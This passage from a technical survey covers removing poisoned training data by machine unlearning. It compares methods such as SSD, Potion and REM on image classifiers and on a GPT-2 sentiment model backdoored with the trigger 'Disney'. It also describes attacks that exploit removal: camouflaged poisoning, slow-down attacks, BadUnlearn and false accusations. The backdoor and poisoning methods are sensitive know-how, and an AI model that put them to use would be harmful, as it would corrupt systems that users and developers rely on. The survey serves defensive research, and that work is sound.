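If the model does not depend on the noise, the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We can learn almost nothing from a single score, but the average over many images can show clearly whether the model depends on the noise. In one experiment with 750 noisy images, the average had an absolute value of 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 afterwards. Chance alone would typically produce about $1/\sqrt{750} = 0.037$, so most of the trace remained.

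The noise test requires only one training run, whereas the stronger membership tests need hundreds of extra models. But because the noise is harmless, a failed test shows that the removal was incomplete, not that the model is dangerous. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore also tested removal with harmful attacks.

### Eight methods with all the poison known

They tested unlearning on an image classifier, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned for 10 epochs to judge whether film reviews were positive. The poison made up about 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data. Besides the noise, they used three attacks:

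- An indiscriminate attack altered images to reduce the classifier's overall accuracy. It could change the pixels without limit, which they accept may be unrealistic.
- Witches' Brew, which targets a single image, worked on fewer than a third of the 100 images they tried, and only those could show whether unlearning had helped.
- A backdoor in GPT-2 used the word "Disney" as its trigger. The attackers falsified the labels of up to 355 training reviews that contained it.

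Each unlearning method was given every poisoned example and could use up to 10% of the original training compute. The table shows the image classifier's results in per cent. The "noise detected" column gives the share of noisy images that the test identified at a false alarm rate of 1%, so the ideal value is 1.0. Noise was added to 1.5% of the images, and the indiscriminate attack used 2.5%.

| Method | What it does | Noise detected | Accuracy, noise | Accuracy, indiscriminate attack |
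|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | Keeps the poisoned model | 2.8 | – | 69.6 |
| Gradient descent | Trains further on the remaining data | 2.8 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same with random noise in each step | 1.5 | 87.3 | 10 |
| CFk | Trains only the last three layers further | 2.7 | 90.2 | 63.8 |
| EUk | Retrains the last three layers from random values | 2.6 | 88.8 | 43.3 |
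| Gradient ascent | Increases the loss on the poison | 1.8 | 62.1 | 10 |
| NegGrad+ | Combines ascent on the poison with descent on the rest | 2.4 | 85.0 | 10 |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy to imitate the old model except on the poison | – | – | 84.2 |
| Retraining | Starts again without the poison | 1.0 | 89.9 | 89.2 |

None of the methods matched retraining. Plain gradient descent repaired most of the damage from the indiscriminate attack but removed none of the noise. Noisy gradient descent removed more of the noise than any other method in the table, but after the indiscriminate attack it left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. CFk and EUk made the damage from that attack worse, probably because they don't change the earlier, poisoned layers. Selective Synaptic Dampening, the eighth method, did not remove the noise at any of the settings tested.

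(The paper's text describes SCRUB as a complete failure against the indiscriminate attack, but its own figures show a rise in accuracy from 69.6% to 84.2%.)

Gradient ascent had some effect against Witches' Brew but lowered accuracy by far more than ten points. No method removed the "Disney" backdoor from GPT-2, and EUk left the model unable to produce correct labels. Success on one model also did not reliably predict success on the other. On GPT-2, noisy gradient descent removed most of the trace of the noise when 2.5% of the data contained it, but accuracy fell to 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining.

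### Why knowing all the poison was not enough

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poison changes a model more than ordinary data does, so undoing it takes more steps than the compute limit allows. They checked this with logistic regression on features from a clean ResNet-18. Removing 384 poisoned examples changed the model much more than removing 384 random clean ones.

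Their second explanation is that poison moves the model in a direction that clean data do not affect. In the two-parameter model above, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $b$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is 0 in every clean example, so training on clean data never changes the value the attacker gave $b$. In a linear regression with artificial data, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the change needed to undo the poison was almost at right angles to the gradients from clean examples.

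This explains why further training on clean data fails, but not why gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening struggle, since they all use the poisoned examples. The difficulty with these methods may be judging how much to change the model. Increasing the loss on an image labelled "bird" trains the model not to answer "bird", but doesn't train it to give any particular answer instead, and the procedure doesn't limit the change to the trigger. Both experiments also used models far simpler than the networks that the explanations are about.

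### More favourable results

The *MUBox* tests also gave each unlearning method all the poisoned data to remove. Li and colleagues found that success varied greatly with the type of attack, and that even methods that had won unlearning competitions were unreliable across tasks. They ran each method with the settings from its original paper, so some might have done better with tuning.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) reports much better results for language models that summarise documents. The attackers tampered with the summaries in the fine-tuning data to reverse their sentiment, add abusive language, distort facts or introduce demographic bias. The defence finds examples with unusually high influence on the model, checks them for suspicious content and applies gradient ascent to those it flags. Across nine models and six datasets, this restored 85.3% of the original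 behaviour on average, using a quarter to a sixth of the computation needed for full retraining. ROUGE, a standard score for the overlap between a summary and a reference text, fell by less than 0.6%.

As a side effect of the poisoning, models tended to copy sentences from the document instead of writing new ones. Unlearning restored 94% to 96% of their original tendency to rephrase. A developer who checked only ROUGE could have missed the copying, because the attacks were designed to leave that score almost unchanged.

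Gradient ascent ruined the image classifier but worked here, probably in part because the type of attack was different. The summarisation poison has no trigger and changes the model's ordinary output, so the developer can see the problem in everyday documents and measure whether it is shrinking. Thota and Nilizadeh also use a looser standard. They count an average recovery of 85.3% as a success, though it leaves about 15% of the damage, while Pawelczyk and colleagues count anything short of retraining as a failure. Recovery fell to between 78% and 82% when attackers adapted to the defence, for example by writing poison with only moderate influence.

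### When the developer misses some of the poison

Suppose five contributors each supply 100 images with the same trigger, and the developer finds only four of the contributors. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tested a similar case in 2024. The attack put a small white patch on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training data, and gave them all the same label. Retraining without the known poison brought no improvement when the developer knew of less than 80% of it. At 80%, the 100 remaining images were still enough for the new model to learn the backdoor.

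Retraining worked better against a second kind of poison, which swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. Accuracy improved steadily as the developer identified more of the false labels.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain such differences by how much the poisoned examples have in common, which they call regularity. A trigger is highly regular, so the model learns the rule from a few examples and then applies it to every image with the patch. Random false labels have no common pattern, so each one that the developer misses does little damage beyond its own image. The swapped cats and dogs are in between.

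The share of the poison that the developer finds is therefore a poor measure of safety. In the *Δ-Influence* experiments, removing 19.4% of the Witches' Brew images stopped the attack, while here removing 80% did not. FedRecover tolerated a fair number of missed attackers, but its main test used an attack on general accuracy. That kind of attack weakens as attackers are removed, but a backdoor may stay just as strong.

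### Selective Synaptic Dampening

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed the patch backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned images, or 50, were known. SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known poison than to the training data as a whole. It does no further training, so the model can't relearn the backdoor from the undiscovered poison.

Let $F_i^{\text{known}}$ be the importance of weight $\theta_i$ for the known poison and $F_i^{\text{all}}$ its importance for all the data. SSD estimates both from the squared derivatives of the loss. It then changes the weight as follows:

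$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{F_i^{\text{all}}}{F_i^{\text{known}}},\, 1\right)\theta_i \qquad \text{if } F_i^{\text{known}} > \alpha\, F_i^{\text{all}}$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$, which controls how many weights SSD changes, and $\lambda$, which controls how much it shrinks them. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight with an importance of 50 for the poison and 0.5 for all the data shrinks to a hundredth of its value. A weight with importances of 2 and 1 stays the same.

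A small sample of the poison is enough because all the poisoned images contain the same trigger, and the model probably uses the same weights to recognise it in each of them. The undiscovered poisoned images are still in the full dataset, but they are too small a part of it to affect $F_i^{\text{all}}$ much.

SSD failed completely on the swapped cat and dog labels. With the patch backdoor, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important to the poison as to the other data, but with the swapped labels no weight reached 200 times. This suggests that the confusion is spread over many weights that the model also needs for other purposes, which may also explain why SSD could not remove Pawelczyk and colleagues' noise, which is different in every image.

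Even where SSD worked, it reduced accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 8.94 points, from 90.52%. It took under two minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining. But the results depended heavily on $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, and a developer facing a real attack has no set of known correct answers to use in choosing them.

### Potion

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improves SSD in two ways. It changes the importance measure to produce fewer extreme values, because these had led SSD to shrink weights that the model needed. It also chooses the settings with a simple search, which starts with a very mild change and gradually strengthens it until the model's agreement with the attacker's labels on the known poison has fallen to a fifth of its original level.

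The search stops above zero because some of the attacker's labels are correct. With ten classes, about a tenth of the randomly chosen images already belong to the attacker's class, and the only way to make the model reject those labels is to damage it.

The next table shows averages over tests in which the developer knew between 10% and 100% of the poison. The first three columns of figures give accuracy on images with the trigger, as a percentage of what retraining without any poison would achieve. The last column gives the percentage-point change in ordinary accuracy after using Potion. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet.

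| Images and trigger | Poisoned model | Retraining without the known poison | Potion | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, fixed patch | 18.2 | 40.7 | 93.7 | −1.4 |
| Imagenette, fixed patch | 12.6 | 25.8 | 97.3 | −0.5 |
| Imagenette, patch in a random corner | 56.3 | 65.4 | 97.7 | −1.6 |
| Imagenette, faint waves over the whole image | 14.3 | 26.2 | 80.8 | −2.1 |
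| ImageNet, fixed patch | 11.0 | 39.8 | 70.8 | −0.4 |

On the CIFAR images, SSD scored 83.4% and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, so Potion did better on both measures. Potion still recovered 68% on average when the developer knew of only one poisoned image, though this varied widely between tests and it did not work at all for the patch in a random corner.

Potion was less effective against the waves, perhaps because they blend into the picture, and against the patch on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Schoepf and colleagues did not test Potion on false labels without a trigger, since such examples have no common feature for it to remove. A later comparison tested it on these examples.

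### Redirection for Erasing Memory

That comparison is in the 2025 paper on REM, which aims to work on both regular and irregular poison. Its starting point is that a developer has to train on the remaining data to restore accuracy, and that these data may contain more poison. REM gives the poison somewhere else to go:

1. Add new neurons with random weights to the poisoned model.
2. Increase the loss on the known poison in the original part of the model, without using any other data, until the model stops giving the false labels.
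3. Train the enlarged model on all the data, including the poison. Every example passes through the original part. All the known poison also passes through one particular set of new neurons, while each other example passes through its own random set.
4. Delete the new neurons.

During the third step, the method keeps increasing the original part's loss on the known poison. This makes the new neurons the easiest place for the model to store the false labels, and undiscovered poison should end up there too. In a test with half the poison known, the original part gave the attacker's label on 99% of the poisoned images before unlearning. Afterward, this fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing.

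Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results over patch backdoors, swapped classes and random false labels, with between 10% and 100% of the poison known:

| Method | Correct on the corrupted images (%) | Correct on clean test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 |
| Retraining without the known poison | 53.6 | 90.5 |
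| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 |

Potion's accuracy on clean images fell to 53.1% because it kept shrinking weights while searching for a common pattern that the irregular poison did not have. Using Potion is therefore a considerable risk for a developer who does not know the type of poison. REM used the same settings throughout and had no such collapse.

In REM, undiscovered poison passes through random sets of new neurons, so it may not follow the path that the known poison opened up. A version that used the full set of poisoned images to assign the paths did somewhat better. The first column of results was measured on the corrupted training images, so it does not directly show how the model treats new images with the trigger. The tests covered only small image classifiers and attackers who did not know about the defence.

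The way these experiments chose the known poison matters even more for removing contributors. The known examples were a random sample of all the poison, but a developer who catches one of two attackers has all of that attacker's examples and none of the other's. If both attackers used the same trigger, the caught attacker's examples may represent the other's well enough. If they used different triggers, SSD or Potion would target the wrong weights and probably leave the second attacker's backdoor in place.

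### Checks before deployment

If the developer knows the trigger, the main check is to add it to fresh inputs from outside the attacker's target class and count how often the cleaned model gives the attacker's answer and how often it gives the right one. If 300 independent inputs produce no successful attack, the developer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. The inputs should include variations, such as the trigger in other positions. Running the same inputs without the trigger shows how many of the wrong answers are ordinary mistakes.

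The developer should measure ordinary accuracy on a trusted set, because a repaired model's correct answers would be marked wrong wherever the training data still has false labels. The developer should also test the model on the removed contributor's examples separately from new ones. When only a small number of labels had been swapped, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found models that did well on new images but still repeated the false labels on the images they had trained on.

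A developer who does not know the trigger may still have unrecognised examples of it in the suspect's data, which the provenance records identify. Suppose the suspect labelled 2,000 images and independent labellers disagree with 100 of those labels. If the cleaned model still gives the suspect's label for most of the 100, the removal has probably failed. This check does not work for attacks such as Witches' Brew, which use correct labels, or in federated learning, where the server does not have the examples.

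A developer can also prepare for removals by adding Pawelczyk and colleagues' noise to some of each contributor's examples before the original training. If a contributor's noise is still detectable after unlearning, the method did not fully remove that contributor's data. A backdoor could remain even if the noise is undetectable, because the methods that dealt best with the noise were not reliable against the other attacks.

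Thota and Nilizadeh offer a test for poisoned summarisation models that needs neither the trigger nor the training data. When they changed documents slightly without altering the meaning, poisoned models reacted two to three times as strongly as clean ones. The test separated the two groups perfectly in their standard experiments, but the attacks in those experiments had no trigger. A model with a hidden backdoor might behave normally in this test.

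Tests cannot rule out a trigger that nobody has thought to try. A developer who cannot find the trigger should therefore use a model known to have been made without the suspect's data: one fully retrained without them, a stored model never trained on them, or a checkpoint from before they entered training. Approximate unlearning can serve as a stopgap until that model is ready. If the same wrong answer reappears after deployment, the developer should run traceback again on the remaining contributors.

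## Attacks that exploit the removal of data

An attacker who can cause a removal, or take part in one, can use the defence against the developer. A request may be enough to cause one, because laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their personal data erased. An attacker can also cause a removal by making another contributor look guilty, or take part in one by sending false updates while the server rebuilds a federated model.

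### Camouflaged poisoning

In camouflaged poisoning, the attacker supplies both poisoned data and a camouflage set that cancels the poison's effect during training. The trained model behaves normally, but when the developer removes the camouflage set and retrains, the attack takes effect.

Suppose a model is the average of its training data. A thousand honest values average 0, ten poisoned values are each 50, and ten camouflage values are each −50. The model is 0, as it would be without the attacker's data. Retraining without the camouflage values gives 500/1010, or about 0.5.

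Di, Douglas and colleagues introduced this attack in *Hidden Poison* (2023). They wanted the model to misclassify one chosen image, but only after the removal. In their example, a social media platform filters unsafe pictures, and the attacker gets a damaging picture of a politician past the filter just before an election. Both the poison, made with the Witches' Brew method, and the main version of the camouflage consisted of correctly labelled images with tiny changes, so an inspector would probably notice nothing in either set.

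The table shows how often the poison worked without the camouflage, and how often the camouflage hid it in those cases. The last column is the product of the two. Each result comes from at most ten trials, so the percentages are rough.

| Model and task | Poison, share of clean data | Camouflage, share of clean data | Poison worked | Camouflage hid it | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, animals or machines, smaller changes | 0.2% | 0.4% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
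| Linear classifier, animals or machines, larger changes | 0.2% | 0.4% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| VGG-16, Imagenette | 6.3% | 6.3% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 6.3% | 6.3% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| ResNet-18, Imagewoof (dog breeds) | 6.6% | 6.6% | 50% | 75% | 38% |

On CIFAR-10, with poison and camouflage data each making up 0.6% of the training set, the camouflage worked at least 70% of the time for four neural networks and about 30% of the time for two others. Accuracy on other images hardly changed, except on Imagenette and Imagewoof, where it changed by up to seven percentage points. An attacker can make up for a low success rate by testing several attempts in advance. If one attempt in five succeeds, ten attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. The attacker needs to know a good deal, however, including how a similar trained model responds to new images.

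Exact retraining does not help if the developer removes only the camouflage, because it produces the model the attacker wants, one trained on the honest data and the poison. A removal method that comes closer to exact retraining therefore serves the attacker better. Di and colleagues also found the attack effective against one approximate method, Amnesiac Unlearning.

Later attacks extend the idea to backdoors. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker waits until the developer has tested and deployed the model, asks for the camouflage to be removed, and then uses the trigger. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a version with correctly labelled images in which removing a small part of the camouflage is enough to activate the backdoor. This attack worked with several removal methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10.

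### Removing the poison along with the camouflage

If the poison and the camouflage came from one account, the developer can defeat the attack by removing all of that account's data. In the averaging example, this returns the model to 0. The developer loses this protection by letting contributors withdraw individual examples. An attacker can also get around it by using fake identities to supply the poison from one account and the camouflage from another.

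The developer could then trigger the attack without receiving a deletion request. Di and colleagues also tested a simpler camouflage for two-class problems, which repeats the poisoned images with the opposite labels. Those labels are wrong, so a screening tool could flag the camouflage account and leave the correctly labelled poison in place. Deleting every image that appears with both labels removes both the poison and the camouflage, but this works only against the simpler version.

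Checking that the data in a removal request were in the training set does not help either, because the data in these attacks were in it. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) surveys two other checks. One compares the model's performance on clean data with its performance on the data in the request, and refuses the request if the gap is too large. The other drops examples from the request if their gradients differ from those of other examples in the same class.

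Refusing a request to delete data may be illegal if the data is personal. If a request is suspicious, a better response is to remove all the data from the requester's account and from any other accounts that appear to belong to the same person.

The developer has no failure to trace until the attack succeeds, and Witches' Brew was among the hardest attacks to trace in the tests by Rose and colleagues.

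### Slow-down attacks

Poisoned data can also make removal expensive without making the model worse. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, attacked a removal method for simple models such as logistic regression. The method adds random noise during training and handles each removal with a fast approximate update. It keeps an upper limit $\beta$ on the accumulated error, and retrains from scratch once $\beta$ is too large for the noise to mask. After each removal,

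$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma\,\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert X\Delta\rVert$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters, $X$ contains the features of the remaining examples and $\gamma$ depends on the loss function. Because $\Delta$ appears twice, a removal that changes the parameters four times as much adds 16 times as much to $\beta$. The attacker supplies slightly altered examples whose removal will change the parameters a lot, then asks for their deletion one by one.

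This table gives the average number of removals that the developer could handle with fast updates before having to retrain:

| Data | Ordinary removals | Poisoned removals | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 | 132 | 8.15 | 93.8% |
| All ten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74.1% |
| Pictures of clothing | 119 | 38.9 | 67.5% |
| Motion data from smartphones | 42.2 | 8.95 | 78.8% |

The models' accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. An attacker who had only similar data did almost as well as one with the developer's own training data.

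If retraining takes 1,000 times as long as a fast update, roughly the ratio that Marchant and colleagues quote from earlier work, then an ordinary removal for the digits 3 and 8 takes as long as about 8.5 updates on average, and a poisoned one about 110. The attack makes removal take 13 times as long, but this is still about a ninth of the time needed to retrain for every request. With less noise and a weaker penalty on large parameters, some poisoned requests led to retraining every time.

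The developer can make retraining less frequent by adding noise or strengthening that penalty, but this lowers accuracy somewhat. With the strongest settings tested, 512 poisoned examples could be removed between retrainings, but accuracy fell from 95% to about 92%. Filtering out highly influential examples would also discard some legitimate ones. Poisoned data cannot slow down a method that always takes the same number of steps, but Marchant and colleagues warn that it might instead make the removal incomplete.

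Removing data by contributor is a simpler way to limit forced retraining. At the rate for the digits 3 and 8, 500 separate requests would force about 55 retrainings. If the developer treats all the data from one account as one removal, that account can force only one. The attacker would need many accounts to force more, so the cost of registering accounts also affects this attack. Sharding further reduces the computation, because each forced retraining involves only one shard.

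### BadUnlearn: poisoning the recovery

Undetected attackers can attack again when FedRecover or a similar method collects exact updates from the remaining clients. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes BadUnlearn, in which malicious clients behave honestly during the original training, then send updates during recovery that pull the recovered model back towards the poisoned one.

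In the experiments, 20 of 100 clients attacked the original training on handwritten digits, and the server removed all 20. Then 16 of the remaining 80 attacked the recovery. The table gives the resulting test errors, in per cent, for three ways of combining the clients' updates. UnlearnGuard is the defence that Wang and colleagues propose.

| | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
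| Poisoned model | 23 | 41 | 20 |
| FedRecover, no attack during recovery | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| FedRecover with BadUnlearn | 24 | 39 | 23 |
| UnlearnGuard (distance) with BadUnlearn | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| UnlearnGuard (direction) with BadUnlearn | 6 | 9 | 6 |

BadUnlearn removed nearly all the benefit of FedRecover. It worked about as well when the attackers did not know the honest clients' updates or how the server combined them. When nobody had attacked the original training, BadUnlearn did little damage, because it pulled the recovered model towards a clean one.

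In the backdoor test with plain averaging, the recovered model had a test error of only 4%, but the backdoor still worked on 98% of target inputs. Both versions of UnlearnGuard reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1% or less. The median and the trimmed mean had already blocked this backdoor during the original training, so BadUnlearn had almost no backdoor effect to preserve.

The server cannot avoid the problem by replaying only the stored updates. This again worked badly and left a test error of 85 to 90%.

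### UnlearnGuard and its guarantee

UnlearnGuard estimates each client's update from the stored history, as FedRecover does, but decides differently when to ask for an exact one. The distance version accepts an estimate $\hat g_t^i$ if it is no further from the client's recent stored updates than those updates are from one another:

$$\max_{s}\,\lVert \hat g_t^i - \bar g_s^i\rVert \;\le\; \max_{s,\,s'}\,\lVert \bar g_s^i - \bar g_{s'}^i\rVert$$

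Here $s$ and $s'$ range over the current round and the five before it. If a client's stored updates in those rounds run from 2.0 to 2.6, the largest gap between them is 0.6. The server would accept an estimate of 2.3 and reject one of 3.0, which is 1.0 away from the lowest update. All clients send exact updates in the first five rounds. After that, the server asks a client for an exact update only when it rejects the estimate.

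The direction version compares the angles of the updates and rescales accepted estimates to the usual length of the client's updates. Its printed condition seems to be wrong, because it sets a maximum similarity instead of a minimum. Since it also allows a stored update to be compared with itself, which gives the highest possible similarity, every estimate would pass. The text describes the sensible rule of accepting estimates that point the same way as the stored updates.

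Both filters check the server's own estimates, not the exact updates that clients send, so UnlearnGuard's protection probably comes mostly from requesting those updates less often, which gives attackers fewer chances to interfere.

UnlearnGuard has the same theoretical guarantee as FedRecover, a bound on the distance from a retrained model. For both methods, it requires that the loss is bowl-shaped, the estimates have limited errors and the server detects every malicious client. BadUnlearn depends on clients that the server has not detected, so the guarantee does not cover the attack that UnlearnGuard is meant to stop.

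The evidence that UnlearnGuard defends against BadUnlearn is experimental and comes entirely from one small network and handwritten digits, but within those limits it is encouraging. Even against attackers who knew the filter, the direction version's error was 5 to 8% and the distance version's was 6 to 16%. As the share of attackers in the recovery rose from 5% to 50%, FedRecover's error rose from 12% to 89%, while UnlearnGuard's remained stable.

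Wang and colleagues did not test full retraining against clients that start attacking late. Full retraining would give such clients even more opportunities to attack, because it asks every client for updates in every round. The server should keep running its detector during the recovery, whichever method it uses.

### False accusations

An attacker can also try to get an honest contributor removed, perhaps to exclude a competitor or to deprive the model of data that only that contributor has. One way, which Shan and colleagues call a false flag attack, is to craft and report an input that the model gets wrong in a way that makes traceback blame an innocent contributor.

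The method of Shan and colleagues can recognise many failures that have nothing to do with poison. An ordinary mistake depends on most of the training data, so unlearning any large cluster changes it. If the first round of unlearning cannot rule out any cluster as the source, the method classifies the failure as unrelated to poison. It never wrongly attributed a failure to poison in tests on ordinary mistakes and on four attacks that alter only the input. But none of those inputs was designed to frame anyone, a harder case that Shan and colleagues leave to future work.

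An attacker may not need to craft an input to implicate a rival. UTrace's threshold flags an honest contributor for about one in 1,000 ordinary mistakes. If an attacker reports 1,000 ordinary mistakes as attacks, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one report implicates a particular rival is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. Rose and colleagues assume that the people who report failures are honest, but acknowledge that dishonest ones could overload the service or incriminate a data owner, and that a false accusation could have legal consequences.

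An attacker could also get an honest contributor's data removed by imitating it. The attacker would copy the data's style and subjects and add poison, so that a method that groups similar data flags both accounts. Defences that penalise clients for sending similar updates are especially vulnerable, because an attacker who can copy another client's update can get both clients penalised.

### Signed commitments and appeals

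Rose and colleagues suggest cryptographic commitments as a remedy for dishonest reports. A commitment is a short code that binds someone to a piece of data without revealing it. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, use commitments in Arc, a system for auditing models trained on private data. It works as follows:

1. Each contributor commits to its data before training. Signatures then link all the commitments to the finished model.
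2. Everyone who receives a prediction also gets a signed receipt that ties it to the model and the input.
3. Anyone who wants an investigation has to present a receipt, and the system rejects the request if the input or output does not match.
4. The contributors supply their data again for the analysis. If someone's data differ from the commitment, or someone tries to stop the analysis, the system identifies that party.

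An attacker therefore cannot invent a prediction, and a guilty contributor cannot substitute clean data once an investigation begins. Lycklama and colleagues report that their method checks the commitments up to 10,000 times as fast as the alternatives they tested.

A valid receipt shows that the model gave a certain output for a certain input, but not that the input arose naturally, so an attacker can submit a crafted input as an ordinary query and get a genuine receipt for it. Commitments show that data have not changed since training, but poisoned data can have a valid commitment too. They also do not prevent imitation, though dated commitments could show which of two contributors supplied the copied material first. In Arc, the people who request investigations are the only participants without a cryptographic identity, so a developer who wants to limit or penalise false reports has to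 give them one.

An honest contributor needs a chance to appeal before being permanently excluded. Shan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm the traceback result before anyone makes a lasting decision. The developer can stop accepting new data from the suspect, show the suspect the evidence and repeat the traceback on failures it found independently. The repeat traceback should clear most honest contributors, except perhaps those whose data are unusual.

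Appeals take time, during which the poisoned model may stay in use. A developer with a stored model trained without the suspect's data can serve that model in the meantime and reverse the decision if the appeal succeeds. Appeals also give real attackers a chance to argue their case and learn how the detector works.

### Who may trigger a removal and what to check afterwards

The cases support letting anyone report a failure or ask for their own data to be deleted, but letting only the developer decide which data to remove. They also support giving the resulting model the same tests as a new one.

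A report against a contributor should not be enough to remove their data. The developer should first reproduce the failure, confirm it on other inputs and hear from the contributor. Contributors can withdraw their own data without giving a reason, but the developer should confirm their identity and remove their whole sub-dataset in one operation. The developer should take the data from its own records rather than from a copy supplied with the request. Liu and colleagues describe attacks on approximate removal methods, in which users damage the model by requesting the removal of altered examples that were never in the training set. The developer can detect these requests by comparing hashes of the submitted examples with hashes of the stored data.

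After removing a contributor's data, the developer should repeat the tests for known triggers and past failures, even if the contributor left voluntarily and the developer used exact retraining. In federated learning, these tests should use data that the clients did not supply. No test is likely to find the single image that a camouflaged attack targets, so the developer should also record which accounts left and when. If a new failure appears, the developer can run the same input through the earlier model. If only the newer model fails, the removed data may have been hiding poison that is still in the training set, and the developer should look for it first in data from accounts linked to the one that left.

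Liu and colleagues also list returning to the earlier model as a way to recover from such an attack. That may not be lawful after a privacy request, since the earlier model was trained on the data the person asked to have erased. The developer may have to delete that model too. If so, the developer can still make some comparison with it if its answers to a large, varied set of test inputs were saved before the removal.
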